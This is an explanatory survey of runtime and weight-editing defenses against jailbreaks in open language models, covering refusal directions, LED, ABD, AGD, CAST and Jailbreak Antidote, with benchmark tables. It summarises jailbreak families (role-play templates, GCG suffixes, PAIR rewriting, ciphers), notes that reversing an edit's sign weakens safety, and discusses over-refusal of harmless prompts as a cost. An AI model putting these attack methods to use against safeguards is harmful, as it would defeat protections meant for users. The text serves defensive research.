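# Inference-time editing of safety layers and sparse activations as a defense against jailbreaks

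## What runtime editing is and what it defends against

Runtime editing is a group of methods for defending large language models, the programs behind chat assistants, against jailbreaks. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with one it would otherwise refuse. A runtime edit changes numbers inside the model while it processes the prompt, so that the model still refuses.

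A safety-trained model declines a request for instructions to make a bomb, but it may answer if the user sets the same request inside a hypothetical story. In an illustration from *AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025), the operator then adds a fixed list of numbers to the model's internal state as it processes the story, and the reply becomes "I can't help with that". The operator changes neither the prompt nor the model's weights, the billions of numbers set by training.

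The defense assumes the attacker controls only the prompt. Anyone who runs their own copy of the model can leave the edit out or reverse it. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) warn in *Jailbreak Antidote* that reversing the sign of their edit makes a model less safe. The defender needs access to the model's internals, so researchers mostly test these methods on open models, whose weights anyone can download. Most of the evidence comes from open models with 2 to 72 billion weights, released in 2023 and 2024, which are well behind the best systems of late 2026.

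### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, which appears throughout this literature, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. The vector for one token at one layer is called the hidden state, or activation.

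A layer adds to the hidden state and does not replace it. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write the step in two parts, with x for the hidden state of token number i at the start of a layer:

x̃ᵢ = xᵢ + Attention(x₁, …, xᵢ)

new xᵢ = x̃ᵢ + MLP(x̃ᵢ)

The attention part brings in information from the token itself and the tokens before it. The MLP, or feed-forward block, then works on each token separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into probabilities for the next token, picks a token, appends it and starts again. Each layer adds its output to the hidden state, so a vector added at a middle layer carries through to all the later layers, and one small addition can change a whole answer.

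Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the last prompt token is the only one whose hidden state can draw on the whole prompt. Most methods therefore read the model's state there. To check this choice, Shen and colleagues measured how far each token's hidden state pointed along a safety-related direction, and found that the gap between harmful and harmless prompts was widest at the last token. However, chat software adds template tokens before and after the user's text, and the best token to read differs between models. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) uses the last prompt token for Qwen3-8B and the fifth from the end for Llama-3.1-8B.

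### The refusal direction and the basic edit

To find a refusal direction, a researcher runs the model on a set of harmful prompts, records the hidden state at one layer and one token position, and takes the average. The researcher does the same with harmless prompts and subtracts:

r = (mean hidden state, harmful prompts) − (mean hidden state, harmless prompts)

Subtracting the averages largely cancels out what the two sets have in common, such as grammar or the form of a question. For example, if a hidden state had only two numbers, and harmful prompts averaged (4, 7) and harmless ones (4, 2), then r would be (0, 5), because only the second number differs on average between the two groups.

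The edit itself is one line:

h′ = h + α × r

Here h is the hidden state, h′ the edited one and α the steering strength. In the two-number example, a jailbreak might leave the hidden state at (4, 3), close to the harmless average. An edit with α = 0.8 moves it to (4, 7), where plain harmful requests lie and the model refuses. If α is too small, the edit has no effect, and if it is too large, the text becomes incoherent.

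Arditi and colleagues applied this method to 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters, using 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts. They computed a candidate vector for each layer and each template token after the instruction, then chose the one that performed best on another 32 prompts of each kind. When they added this vector to every token's activations at the layer it came from, the models refused even harmless requests. Gemma 7B, asked for three benefits of yoga, replied that yoga can be dangerous. This is strong evidence that the direction causes refusal rather than merely accompanying it. It also shows the main difficulty with the whole approach, which is that adding the vector induces refusal on any prompt, harmful or not.

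Later groups varied the details of this method. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AdaSteer*, compare harmful prompts that the model refuses with harmful prompts that it answers. Because both sets are harmful, the difference between them reflects refusal more purely. Shen and colleagues pool harmful and harmless prompts and take the direction along which the hidden states vary most.

Such a push may undo a jailbreak by restoring a refusal that the attack suppressed while the model still represented the request as harmful. Shen and colleagues plotted hidden states from Llama-3.1-8B and found that, in the deeper layers, jailbreak prompts lay between the harmful and harmless clusters, as if the attack had moved them partway toward the harmless one. The plot is only suggestive, because the method used to make it, t-SNE, distorts distances. In *Representation Engineering* (2023), Andy Zou and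 colleagues had reported a result that seems to conflict with this. In Vicuna-13B, a direction for harmfulness still separated harmful from harmless instructions more than 90% of the time under successful jailbreaks. The two findings are compatible if harmfulness and refusal are separate directions, which researchers showed in 2025, according to the literature review in *Minionese* (2026).

The single direction is still a simplification. The same review describes work from 2025 that found families of directions that can control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 categories of refusal, from refusals for safety to refusals because the model lacks an ability, and finds a distinct direction for each. The difference may matter less in practice than it seems to, because steering along any of these directions led to much the same trade-off between refusing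 harmful requests and refusing harmless ones.

### The attacks

The tests in this field draw on four main families of attack.

- Role-play templates are ready-made texts, many of them from public websites, that ask the model to play a character to whom the rules do not apply.
- Optimized suffixes come from a search program. The best-known, GCG, uses the model's own gradients to find a string of tokens, usually gibberish, that makes a compliant answer likely when it follows the request.
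- In attacker-model rewriting, a second language model rephrases the request. PAIR, the standard example, repeats this after each failure, using the target's replies.
- Ciphers and encodings disguise the request as code, as scrambled text or in a language that is rare in the training data.

Zhao, Li and Sun (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, give the usual explanation for why disguised requests succeed, which is that models learn to read many forms of text in general training that their safety training never covers. Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, divide jailbreaks into two broad groups: wrappers, which leave the harmful request intact inside other text, and re-writers, which do not. A method that learns by comparing the same words with and without a jailbreak around them can therefore train only on wrappers.

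### How researchers score a defense

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack prompts that get a harmful answer. The defense success rate (DSR) is the share that fail. On the same prompts with the same judge, the two add up to 100%.

A defense's average DSR can look strong or weak depending on the mix of attacks. In Zhao and colleagues' tests for *AdaSteer*, Qwen2.5-7B with no added defense had a DSR of 92% against one role-play template, 88% against GCG and 0% against ciphers. Results also depend on how replies are judged. Early studies searched replies for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", which finds refusals but cannot tell whether the other replies contain anything harmful. Newer studies use another language model as the judge. Shen and colleagues have theirs rate each reply from 1 to 10 and count only a 10 as a jailbreak, so a reply rated 9 counts as a successful defense.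 Because judging methods differ, figures from different papers are rarely comparable.

Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request. Test sets such as XSTest measure it with harmless questions that sound dangerous. The usual metric is the compliance rate, the share of these questions that the model answers in full. Utility is how well the defended model does ordinary tasks. One common measure is the win rate on AlpacaEval, where a judge compares the defended model's answers with the original model's and 50% means parity. Others are MMLU, which tests knowledge, and IFEval, which tests how well the model follows instructions.

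A model can rarely over-refuse and still give poor answers. In the *AdaSteer* comparison on Llama-3.1-8B, the model kept a compliance rate of about 90% under ROSE, a defense that alters the choice of output words and leaves hidden states alone. However, its win rate was under 3%, meaning the judge almost never preferred its answers.

### Weight edits, always-on edits and gated edits

Writers often group together methods that act at different times. A weight edit happens once, before deployment. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Layer-specific Editing* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes one such edit, LED (Layer-specific Editing), which adjusts the weights of selected layers. The edited model then runs like any other. The survey by Zhao, Li and Sun, who also worked on LED, therefore lists it with the defenses that change a model permanently.

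An always-on runtime edit changes the model's hidden state for every prompt, harmful or not, without changing the weights. Jailbreak Antidote, for example, adds the same vector each time, and the operator can adjust its strength without retraining the model.

Neither LED nor Jailbreak Antidote detects jailbreaks. Jailbreak Antidote applies the same shift toward refusal to the model's activations whether the prompt is an attack or a question about yoga. If the model still answers the yoga question, it is because the shift was too small to make it refuse a harmless prompt.

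A gated runtime edit includes a detector. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) introduced one such method, conditional activation steering (CAST). CAST compares the model's hidden state with a vector that represents a category of prompt, and adds a separate refusal vector only if the similarity crosses a threshold. An attack that the detector misses therefore runs on the unmodified model, while a false alarm applies the full edit to a harmless user's prompt.

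Some always-on edits can be built into a model's weights without changing its behavior. Adding a constant vector to every hidden state has the same effect as adding a constant term to the network. In *Tripwire*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) prove an exact equivalence for a related edit that holds chosen neurons, single units in the feed-forward blocks, at constant values. If the developer sets each such neuron's incoming weights to zero and stores the constant as its bias, the altered model computes the same outputs as the runtime version for every input. The choice between the two is then a matter of convenience, mainly whether the operator wants to adjust the edit later. A gated edit behaves differently because it lets harmless prompts through unedited. AdaSteer and AlphaSteer fall between always-on and gated edits. They apply the edit to every prompt, but its size depends on the prompt's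 hidden state.

### From 2023 to 2026

Researchers were steering models through their hidden states before the technique was used against jailbreaks. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) cite earlier methods from 2020 and 2022 that needed a classifier or a new optimization for each goal. Their method needed only a pair of prompts. They subtracted the hidden states for "Hate" from those for "Love", multiplied the difference by a coefficient and added the result to the model's hidden states as it ran. They aimed to control sentiment, topic and toxic language.

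*Representation Engineering* followed in October 2023 with an early test on jailbreaks. Zou and colleagues gave Vicuna-13B 500 new instructions, half of them harmful. The unedited model refused only 16% of the harmful ones when they carried a GCG suffix. An always-on edit raised that to 81%, and a conditional version to 83%. With either edit, the model followed 92% of the harmless instructions, down from 98%.

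Most of the basic methods date from 2024. Singapore Management University and the National University of Singapore published LED in May. Arditi and colleagues, a mostly American and Swiss group, published the refusal direction in June, and IBM Research and the University of Pennsylvania published CAST in September. Jailbreak Antidote, from the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, also appeared that year. In 2025 researchers turned to fitting the edit to the prompt. AdaSteer came out in April from the Harbin Institute of Technology and two Singapore universities, and AlphaSteer in June from Singapore, Harbin and the University of Science and Technology of China in Hefei.

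In 2026, researchers have moved toward editing smaller and more selective targets. Assogba and colleagues, at Apple and ETH Zurich, steer through sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a hidden state as a few active features out of many thousands. *Tripwire*, from Singapore Management University in August, edits individual neurons. The same month, Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026), at Chung-Ang University in South Korea, reported that earlier methods mostly produced short stock refusals. Their method, *ALTSTEER*, was meant to make the edited model explain its refusal and offer a safe alternative. The models have changed less than the methods. *Tripwire* was tested on four models, Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and two sizes of Qwen2.5, all from 2023 or 2024.

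## Editing selected layers

A model such as Llama-2-7B has 32 layers, and a defender has to decide which of them to edit. LED, the 2024 weight edit, chooses layers by testing which deletions stop the model from refusing.

### How LED works

Zhao and colleagues start with a plain harmful request that the model refuses. They delete runs of consecutive layers, from one layer up to half the model, starting at every layer except the first, and give each shortened model the same request. If it produces a harmful answer, every layer in the deleted run gets one point. They add up the points over many harmful prompts, and the layers with the highest totals are the safety layers.

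Llama-2-7B, for example, explained how to siphon gas from a car after layers 3 to 5 were removed. In all four models the group examined, the safety layers were mostly early ones, such as layers 4 to 6 in Llama-2-7B and 2 to 6 in Mistral-7B. However, removing layers can also damage other abilities. Without layers 4 to 7, Llama-2-7B answered a request for a racist joke with nonsense, and the group notes that some early layers are also needed to understand the prompt. A layer can also gain points just because it is next to one that matters, so the count is better for locating a region than a single layer.

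The second step concerns the later layers. Normally a model converts only its last hidden state into scores for the next token. Zhao and colleagues apply the same conversion at every layer while the model processes a successful jailbreak, and compute a toxic score T for each layer:

T = (score of the harmful token) / (highest score of any token)

The harmful token is one that the model produced in its harmful answer, such as "Sure". In the paper's example, a layer gives "Sorry" a score of 0.6 and "Sure" a score of 0.4, so T = 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67. Layers with an average T above 0.5 are "toxic layers". The layer in the example would qualify, even though it scores "Sorry" higher than "Sure".

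The pseudocode in the paper's appendix has a different rule. It divides the score of the strongest refusal token by the highest score, and selects layers where the result is below 0.5. In the same example this gives 0.6/0.6 = 1, so the layer would not qualify. Reproducing LED would require knowing which rule the experiments used. For both main test models, the selected toxic layers were 29, 30 and 31, the last three.

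The third step changes the weights. LED leaves the toxic layers themselves alone, because its developers consider it impractical to find and erase all the harmful knowledge in them. It adjusts the safety layers, plus a few middle layers (13 to 15 in both models), until the toxic layers decode to a refusal. The training loss for each toxic layer is

L = −log P(safe reply | harmful prompt, hidden state at the toxic layer)

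This number is small when the hidden state at that layer already makes a refusal likely. LED trains on 200 plain harmful prompts paired with safe replies, and uses jailbreak prompts only to find the toxic layers. Because LED edits the model's weights, the defender does this only once, and nothing extra runs when a user sends a prompt.

### What LED achieved in 2024

Zhao and colleagues tested LED against five attacks: GCG; PAIR; AutoDAN, which evolves readable jailbreak prompts with a genetic algorithm; GPTFuzzer, which mutates hand-written templates; and DeepInception, which nests the request in stories within stories. LED reduced the average ASR against Mistral-7B from 97% to 11.3%. Mistral's score on MT-Bench, where a judge model rates answers to ordinary questions from 1 to 10, fell from 7.26 to 7.08. With LED, Llama-2-7B, which already had stronger safety training, had an ASR below 1%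 on every attack.

The group also edited one layer of Mistral-7B at a time. Editing layer 4 cut the ASR under PAIR from 85.0% to 12.3%, while editing layer 13 cut it to 19.0% and layer 26 only to 78.4%. These results support the idea that late layers are a poor place for this kind of edit, perhaps because so few layers separate layer 26 from the toxic layers. They support the deletion test less strongly, because layer 13 was not among the five safety layers, yet editing it worked almost as well as editing layer 4 and reduced usefulness less, with an MT-Bench score of 7.13 against 6.94.

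Editing more early layers gave more protection but weakened general performance. With layers 2 to 9 edited, PAIR succeeded only 5.0% of the time, but MT-Bench fell to 6.64 because the model had become too sensitive to harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. Replacing the last three of those layers with layers 13 to 15 raised PAIR's success rate to 8.1% and brought MT-Bench back to 7.08. The group adopted this combination.

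A comparison with LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training small add-on matrices, suggests that the choice of layers only partly explains LED's results. LoRA trained on the same data as LED left Mistral-7B with an average ASR of about 48% over the five attacks. Restricting LoRA to the safety layers helped little, except against GPTFuzzer. More training data helped, but LoRA still did worse than LED. Zhao and colleagues suggest that LED does better because it pushes several layers toward a refusal, while LoRA trains only the final output.

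### The 2026 retest

In August 2026, three of LED's developers tested it again as a baseline for their new method, Tripwire. They used four attacks: GCG; AutoDAN; AmpleGCG, which trains a model to generate GCG-style suffixes; and Jailbreak-R1, which trains an attacker model by reinforcement learning. Zhao and colleagues found that LED still blocked most attacks but damaged ordinary answers much more than the 2024 results had indicated. On Llama-3.1-8B, the ASR was 3.8%, but the MT-Bench score dropped from 6.60 to 5.26 and the model refused 22.5% of the benchmark's harmless questions.

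| Test | Model | Average ASR, before → after LED | MT-Bench, before → after LED | Over-refusal with LED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Mistral-7B | 97.0% → 11.3% | 7.26 → 7.08 | no figure |
| 2024 | Llama-2-7B | 20.8% → 0.4% | 6.55 → 6.48 | no figure |
| 2026 | Llama-2-7B | 43.0% → 4.4% | 4.94 → 4.28 | 8.8% |
| 2026 | Llama-3.1-8B | 33.1% → 3.8% | 6.60 → 5.26 | 22.5% |
| 2026 | Qwen2.5-7B | 24.1% → 4.9% | 7.40 → 5.88 | 11.3% |
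| 2026 | Qwen2.5-32B | 17.2% → 5.6% | 8.23 → 7.68 | 18.8% |

The two rows for Llama-2-7B are the most informative, because both tests used the same model. Its MT-Bench score fell by 1% in the first test and by 13% in the second. The judge had changed between the tests, and the unedited model also scored lower in 2026, so a stricter judge may account for some of the difference. The over-refusal figures come from a search for words such as "cannot", which can also appear in a helpful answer. The researchers who ran the second test also had a new method to promote, and they ran LED with its default settings. Even so, the losses appear on all four models, and they are too large to call negligible, as the 2024 paper did.

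### Activation Boundary Defense

Unlike LED, Activation Boundary Defense (ABD) is an always-on runtime edit. Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025) developed it in *Shaping the Safety Boundaries* after mapping the last-token hidden states of 32,507 prompts in Vicuna-7B. At each layer, the harmful prompts that the model refused formed a cluster, and most successful jailbreaks lay outside it. Gao and colleagues call the edge of this cluster the safety boundary.

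Gao and colleagues tested whether leaving the cluster stops refusals by shifting the hidden states of harmful prompts by a distance r in a random direction. Without a shift, the model refused more than 99% of the prompts. Refusals became rarer as r grew, dropping steeply over a narrow range. This range was between 10 and 20 at the first layer and at larger distances in deeper layers. They conclude that the boundary is tightest in the low and middle layers, which makes those layers the easiest to attack.

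There are two reasons to be cautious about this. Hidden states usually grow in magnitude from layer to layer because each layer adds its output, so a shift of 20 disturbs them less late in the model than early on. The group also counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, so if a random shift turned a reply into gibberish, it would look like a lost refusal.

ABD pulls extreme values back toward the average. It applies this function to individual numbers in the hidden state:

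x′ = α × tanh(β × (x − μ)) + μ

Here x is the original number, x′ the new one and μ the average at that layer, computed from 400 harmful prompts. The function tanh is close to a straight line near zero and levels off at −1 and 1, so x′ stays within α of the average. For example, if μ is 0 and both α and β are 1, 0.2 becomes 0.197 and 3 becomes 0.995. When α times β is close to 1, as it is here, ordinary values hardly change and outliers shrink. But with α = 1 and β = 0.5, the function roughly halves small deviations too.

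An automated search picks the layers, the values of α and β, and the share of each hidden state to edit. It tries a configuration, measures the result and uses it to choose the next one, looking for the highest value of

J = 0.8 × DSR + 0.2 × (1 − share of layers edited)

The search selected layers 5 and 12 in Vicuna-7B, layers 2 and 12 in Llama-2-7B, layers 2, 11 and 14 in the 40-layer Vicuna-13B, and layers 5 and 14 in a small 24-layer Qwen model. Gao and colleagues treat this as confirmation that low and middle layers matter most. This is weak evidence because they started the search with layers 2 and 12 switched on, α = 1 and β = 0.5, and in Llama-2-7B it ended with the same two layers.

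The paper reports an average DSR of over 98%. Results on Llama-2-7B are close to that figure, with ABD stopping every GCG, AutoDAN and DeepInception prompt and 92% of PAIR prompts. ABD was less effective on Vicuna-7B, which has had less safety training. It raised the DSR against GCG from 4% to 100%, but reached only 76% against PAIR, 58% against DeepInception and 44% against AutoDAN. In a larger test, the DSR against AutoDAN was just 21%. The search had used a GCG-style suffix as its practice attack, which may be why ABD did best against suffixes and worst against readable prompts.

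The defense had little effect on speed or answer quality. On Vicuna-7B, the average time per query rose from 2.291 to 2.302 seconds, and a judge's rating of ordinary answers rose slightly, from 3.28 to 3.33 out of 5. One competing defense, which asks the model to analyze the user's intention before it answers, stopped every attack on Vicuna-7B in the same comparison. But it took almost twice as long, and its ordinary answers were rated only 2.69.

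### Adversarial Game Defense

Some methods edit parts of a layer, such as its attention heads, which gather information from other tokens in parallel. *AGD* (Pan, Tian et al., 2025) first corrects attention weights far outside the usual range, then adjusts the outputs of the 16 heads that seem most sensitive to jailbreaks. Two small networks propose changes to each output, one to make the reply more helpful and the other more harmless, until neither can improve its own score by changing its proposal. Finally, a second language model, fine-tuned for safety, shifts the probabilities of the next token.

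The full system reduced ASR to 0% on Vicuna-7B against four attacks. The second model accounts for most of this reduction. Removing it raised ASR to between 60% and 98%, while removing either of the other two parts raised it by at most 4 percentage points. The internal edits look more useful on Llama-2-7B, which already refuses more. On that model, the MT-Bench score was 5.70 with no defense, 4.99 with the second model alone, and 5.34 with the full system. Generating each token took about 1.4 times as long.

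### Why studies disagree about which layers matter

The deletion test placed the safety layers of Llama-2-7B in layers 4 to 6. Two years later, the same laboratory searched this model for safety neurons and found hardly any in the early layers and the most in layers 12 to 16. Results from other groups also differ, and Gao and colleagues list studies that locate the effect of jailbreaks in low, middle and deep layers.

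Gao and colleagues blame small samples for the results they criticize, and they have some evidence. One of the studies they criticize is Jailbreak Antidote, whose plots showed jailbreak prompts lying between the harmful and harmless clusters. Gao and colleagues made the same kind of plot for one middle layer. They saw the same pattern with 60 prompts of each type, but with 500 of each, the jailbreaks clustered on the harmful side.

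The two studies measured different things, so sample size cannot explain why one points to layers 4 to 6 and the other to layers 12 to 16. Deleting a layer tests whether the model needs it. An early layer might play no part in judging harm and still be necessary, for instance because it processes the meaning of the words, which later layers need to recognize harm. The neuron study looked for neurons that activate more strongly on harmful prompts than on harmless ones, which shows where the information is visible. Both results can be right if early layers prepare the information and middle layers represent it in a form that is easy to read.

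Whether a concept can be detected at a given layer also depends on the method used to read it. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) compares two methods on the 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B. Converting hidden states into token scores, as LED does to find toxic layers, recovered nothing from the first 16 layers for any of five families of concepts. A small trained network identified one of those families with 91% accuracy already at layer 5. Harmful content might therefore be present in a jailbroken model well before the last three layers, where LED's toxic score finds it.

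A third approach is to test which layers are enough to produce refusal. Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, copied weights from a safety-trained model into a less safe model of the same design, using one pair of models based on Qwen and one based on Llama. They tested the hybrids on requests that the safe model refused and the less safe model answered. In the Qwen pair, copying every feed-forward block made the hybrid refuse 61 of 100 harmful prompts, while copying all the attention weights made it refuse 8. Copying the feed-forward blocks also made the hybrid refuse 33 of 100 harmless prompts.

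They then copied the feed-forward blocks in groups of four layers, each time adding the group that helped most. Layers 8 to 11 came first in all six searches, across both pairs and three sets of prompts, but copying them alone had a small effect. In the Qwen pair, it produced 13 refusals out of 100, compared with 11 for layers 20 to 23. In the Llama pair, no single group produced more than 2 refusals out of 30. The groups also interact. The Qwen hybrid refused 64 prompts with six of the seven groups copied, but only 61 with all seven. Zong and colleagues describe refusal as concentrated in the middle of the network, but their numbers fit better with a behavior that depends on many layers together, with the middle contributing somewhat more.

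### Whether locating a behavior shows where to edit it

A defender needs to know whether any of these tests can predict where an edit will work. The most direct study, *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), concerns facts rather than refusals. It used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, could state correctly. To locate a fact such as the city where the Space Needle stands, the researchers garbled the model's representation of "Space Needle" so that it no longer gave the right answer. They then restored the original hidden states a few layers at a time and measured how much of the answer's probability came back. Separately, they edited the weights of one layer at a time to replace the fact with a false one, and measured how well each edit worked.

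The location test results were almost unrelated to how well the edits worked. At layer 6, the usual place for such edits, the correlation was slightly negative, at −0.13. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the location results raised this to 94.8%. Some layers were better to edit, whatever the fact. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that the model builds up at others. In their view, the location test shows where the model carries a fact, but not where best to change it.

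Later results are more mixed. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares three methods of locating facts in models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. The methods' results largely agreed, but how well they matched the best layers to edit depended on the model. In one model, Dream, the correlation was only 0.33.

Steering shows a similar gap. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) examines three models that handle several kinds of input, such as text and sound. The layer where information was easiest to read ranged from 29% of the way through the network to the very end, while the best layer to steer was always between 48% and 74%. According to the paper, steering needs a layer where the information has already formed and enough layers remain to act on the change. In *Stories in Space* (2026), steering at a single layer, chosen because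 the relevant concepts were about as readable there as anywhere, did not change the model's behavior. The effect faded within a few layers and reached the output only when a range of layers was steered.

None of these four studies tested jailbreak defenses, so they can only suggest what to expect for refusal. The most relevant evidence on refusal is LED's single-layer experiment, in which editing layer 13, which is not a safety layer, worked nearly as well as editing layer 4. Location tests can narrow the search, but it is safer to try the edit at several depths and measure both refusals and ordinary answers. Arditi and colleagues chose the layer for their refusal direction in much this way.

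## Editing a small share of the hidden state

After choosing a layer, a defender must decide how much of its hidden state to change. Adding a refusal direction normally changes every number, or dimension, in that state. Jailbreak Antidote, the always-on edit from Shen and colleagues, changes about 5% of them. It aims to block jailbreaks while disturbing the model's other abilities as little as possible.

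### How Jailbreak Antidote works

The defender prepares the edit before deployment, using harmless prompts and plain harmful ones but no jailbreaks:

1. Run the model on both kinds of prompt and record the last token's hidden state at several layers.
2. At each of these layers, find the first principal component of the hidden states, which is the direction along which they vary most. This gives a vector d of length 1.
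3. Keep the k% of entries in d that are largest in absolute value, and set the others to zero.

When a user sends a prompt, the system adds what remains of d to the last token's hidden state at each chosen layer:

h′ = h + α × (d ⊙ m)

Here α is the steering strength, and the mask m is a list with 1 for each entry to keep and 0 for the others. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two lists entry by entry.

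For example, suppose the hidden state has only ten dimensions, k is 20% and α is 2. The two largest entries of d are −0.5 and 0.8, so the edit changes only dimensions 2 and 5:

| Dimension | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d | 0.1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| m | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| h | 3 | 1 | −2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 4 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
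| h′ | 3 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 2.1 | 1 | 4 | −1 | 2 | 0 |

The paper sets k to 5%, which in Llama-3.1-8B means about 205 of the 4,096 dimensions. It does not list the layers that the method edits, so anyone reproducing the method would have to choose them. Shen and colleagues sometimes use "neurons" for these dimensions, which are entries of the hidden state rather than units inside a feed-forward block.

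### Whether the direction represents refusal

The first principal component is the direction in which hidden states vary most. It separates harmful from harmless prompts only if harmfulness affects the hidden states more than other differences between prompts, such as topic, length or style.

Suppose half the prompts are harmful, and the average hidden states of harmful and harmless prompts are a distance g apart. This gap contributes g²/4 to the variance along the line between the averages. If g is 4 and nothing else varies along that line, the variance there is 4. If differences in topic produce a variance of 9 along another direction, the first principal component will point in the topic direction, and adding it to a hidden state may have little effect on refusal.

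The risk probably depends on the layer. In Shen and colleagues' plots for Llama-3.1-8B, harmful and harmless prompts are mixed together at layer 4, so the greatest variance there probably reflects some other difference. They separate in deeper layers, where the component is more likely to capture the difference between harmful and harmless prompts.

A principal component also has no fixed sign. If d is the direction of greatest variance, so is −d, and software may return either. With the wrong one, a positive α would make the model less likely to refuse. The defender therefore has to set the sign, for instance by checking which side the harmful prompts lie on. The paper does not explain how it sets the sign.

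A difference of means, which Arditi and colleagues used for their refusal direction, avoids both problems. It always points from the average for harmless prompts to the average for harmful ones, however much the prompts vary in other ways. It can still reflect an irrelevant difference if, for example, the harmful prompts are shorter on average.

A difference of means also has a natural scale, because an α of 1 moves the harmless average onto the harmful one. The first principal component always has length 1, so a suitable α depends on how large a model's hidden states are. Shen and colleagues searched for the values at which replies became incoherent, and settled on a range of −0.5 to 0.5 for Llama-3-70B and −12 to 16 for Gemma-2-9B. They did not test a difference of means in the same setup, so their results do not show which direction defends better.

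### Results on nine models

Shen and colleagues tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a standard test set. They disguised these requests with ten attacks: five role-play templates from a public website, rewrites in the past and future tense, GCG, PAIR, and a random search for effective prompts. For these tests they reused prompts that had succeeded in earlier studies, so the attacks were not tailored to the defense. They measured utility by win rate on AlpacaEval.

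They also ran six rival defenses, all of which work on the prompt:

- In-context learning adds examples of good behavior to the prompt.
- Self-Reminder adds a reminder of the safety rules.
- Paraphrase rewords the prompt.
- The perplexity filter looks for text that does not read like natural language.
- SmoothLLM makes several randomly altered copies of the prompt and combines the results.
- SemanticSmoothLLM does the same with copies that keep the meaning.

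The table compares Jailbreak Antidote with the rival defense that had the highest DSR on each model. All figures are percentages, and the DSRs are averages over the attacks.

| Model | DSR, no defense | DSR, Jailbreak Antidote | DSR, best rival | Win rate, Jailbreak Antidote | Win rate, best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 29.2 | 71.8 | 74.5 (SemanticSmoothLLM) | 52.0 | 31.8 |
| Phi-3-mini | 53.2 | 79.6 | 75.5 (Paraphrase) | 52.2 | 36.4 |
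| Qwen-1.5-7B | 29.2 | 71.8 | 74.5 (SemanticSmoothLLM) | 52.0 | 31.8 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 55.3 | 95.5 | 81.9 (SemanticSmoothLLM) | 51.6 | 32.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 68.9 | 99.4 | 88.1 (SemanticSmoothLLM) | 53.0 | 31.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.1 | 78.0 | 86.6 (SemanticSmoothLLM) | 51.9 | 26.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 54.5 | 78.1 | 79.4 (SemanticSmoothLLM) | 47.4 | 33.9 |
| Llama-3-70B | 61.4 | 100 | 88.2 (SmoothLLM) | 53.5 | 35.1 |
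| Qwen-2-72B | 62.7 | 93.9 | 72.3 (SemanticSmoothLLM) | 52.8 | 30.4 |

Jailbreak Antidote raised the DSR on every model, but its effectiveness varied widely. On Llama-3-8B, the DSR rose from 68.9% to 99.4%. On Llama-3.1-8B, a later model of the same size, it reached only 78.0%, while SemanticSmoothLLM reached 86.6%. But SemanticSmoothLLM cut that model's win rate to 26.6%, while Jailbreak Antidote left it at 51.9%. An operator who cares about the quality of ordinary answers would probably still prefer Jailbreak Antidote, which also adds almost nothing to the running time.

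Shen and colleagues suggest that larger models benefit more because they have more capacity to represent safety. The figures give this only limited support. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen-2 did slightly better than the 72-billion one, and the two 8-billion Llama models ended up 21 percentage points apart.

The win rate is slightly above 50% on eight of the nine models, which would mean the edit improved ordinary answers. There is no obvious reason for a push toward refusal to improve them, and a gain of two or three points could be due to chance or to the biases of the judge model, Llama-3-70B. Llama-3-8B's score on MMLU, the knowledge test, barely changed, from 66.7 to 67.4. These results suggest that the edit did little harm to ordinary answers at the chosen strengths. However, the researchers tuned α separately for each model, and the paper describes no separate set of prompts for tuning.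 If they tuned α on the test prompts, the results would look better than an operator could expect on new ones.

The table also appears to contain an error. The rows for Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-1.5-7B have the same DSR for the undefended model, Jailbreak Antidote and all six rivals. Two models from different developers are unlikely to match to a decimal place in eight separate measurements, so one row is probably a copy of the other. The peer-reviewed version that Shen and colleagues published at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference, has the same duplicate. The paper doesn't show which model the numbers belong to, so the table in effect supports conclusions about eight models.

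In a smaller test, Shen and colleagues kept the defense fixed and used GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN to generate new prompts against the defended model. These attacks are adaptive because they use the target's responses, but nobody designed them to defeat this defense. On Llama-3-8B, the DSR was 93% against GCG, 95% against PAIR and 91% against AutoDAN, so between 5% and 9% of attacks succeeded, compared with 0.6% on average when the group reused old prompts. On Llama-2-7B, the edit raised the DSR against GCG from 46% to 83%.

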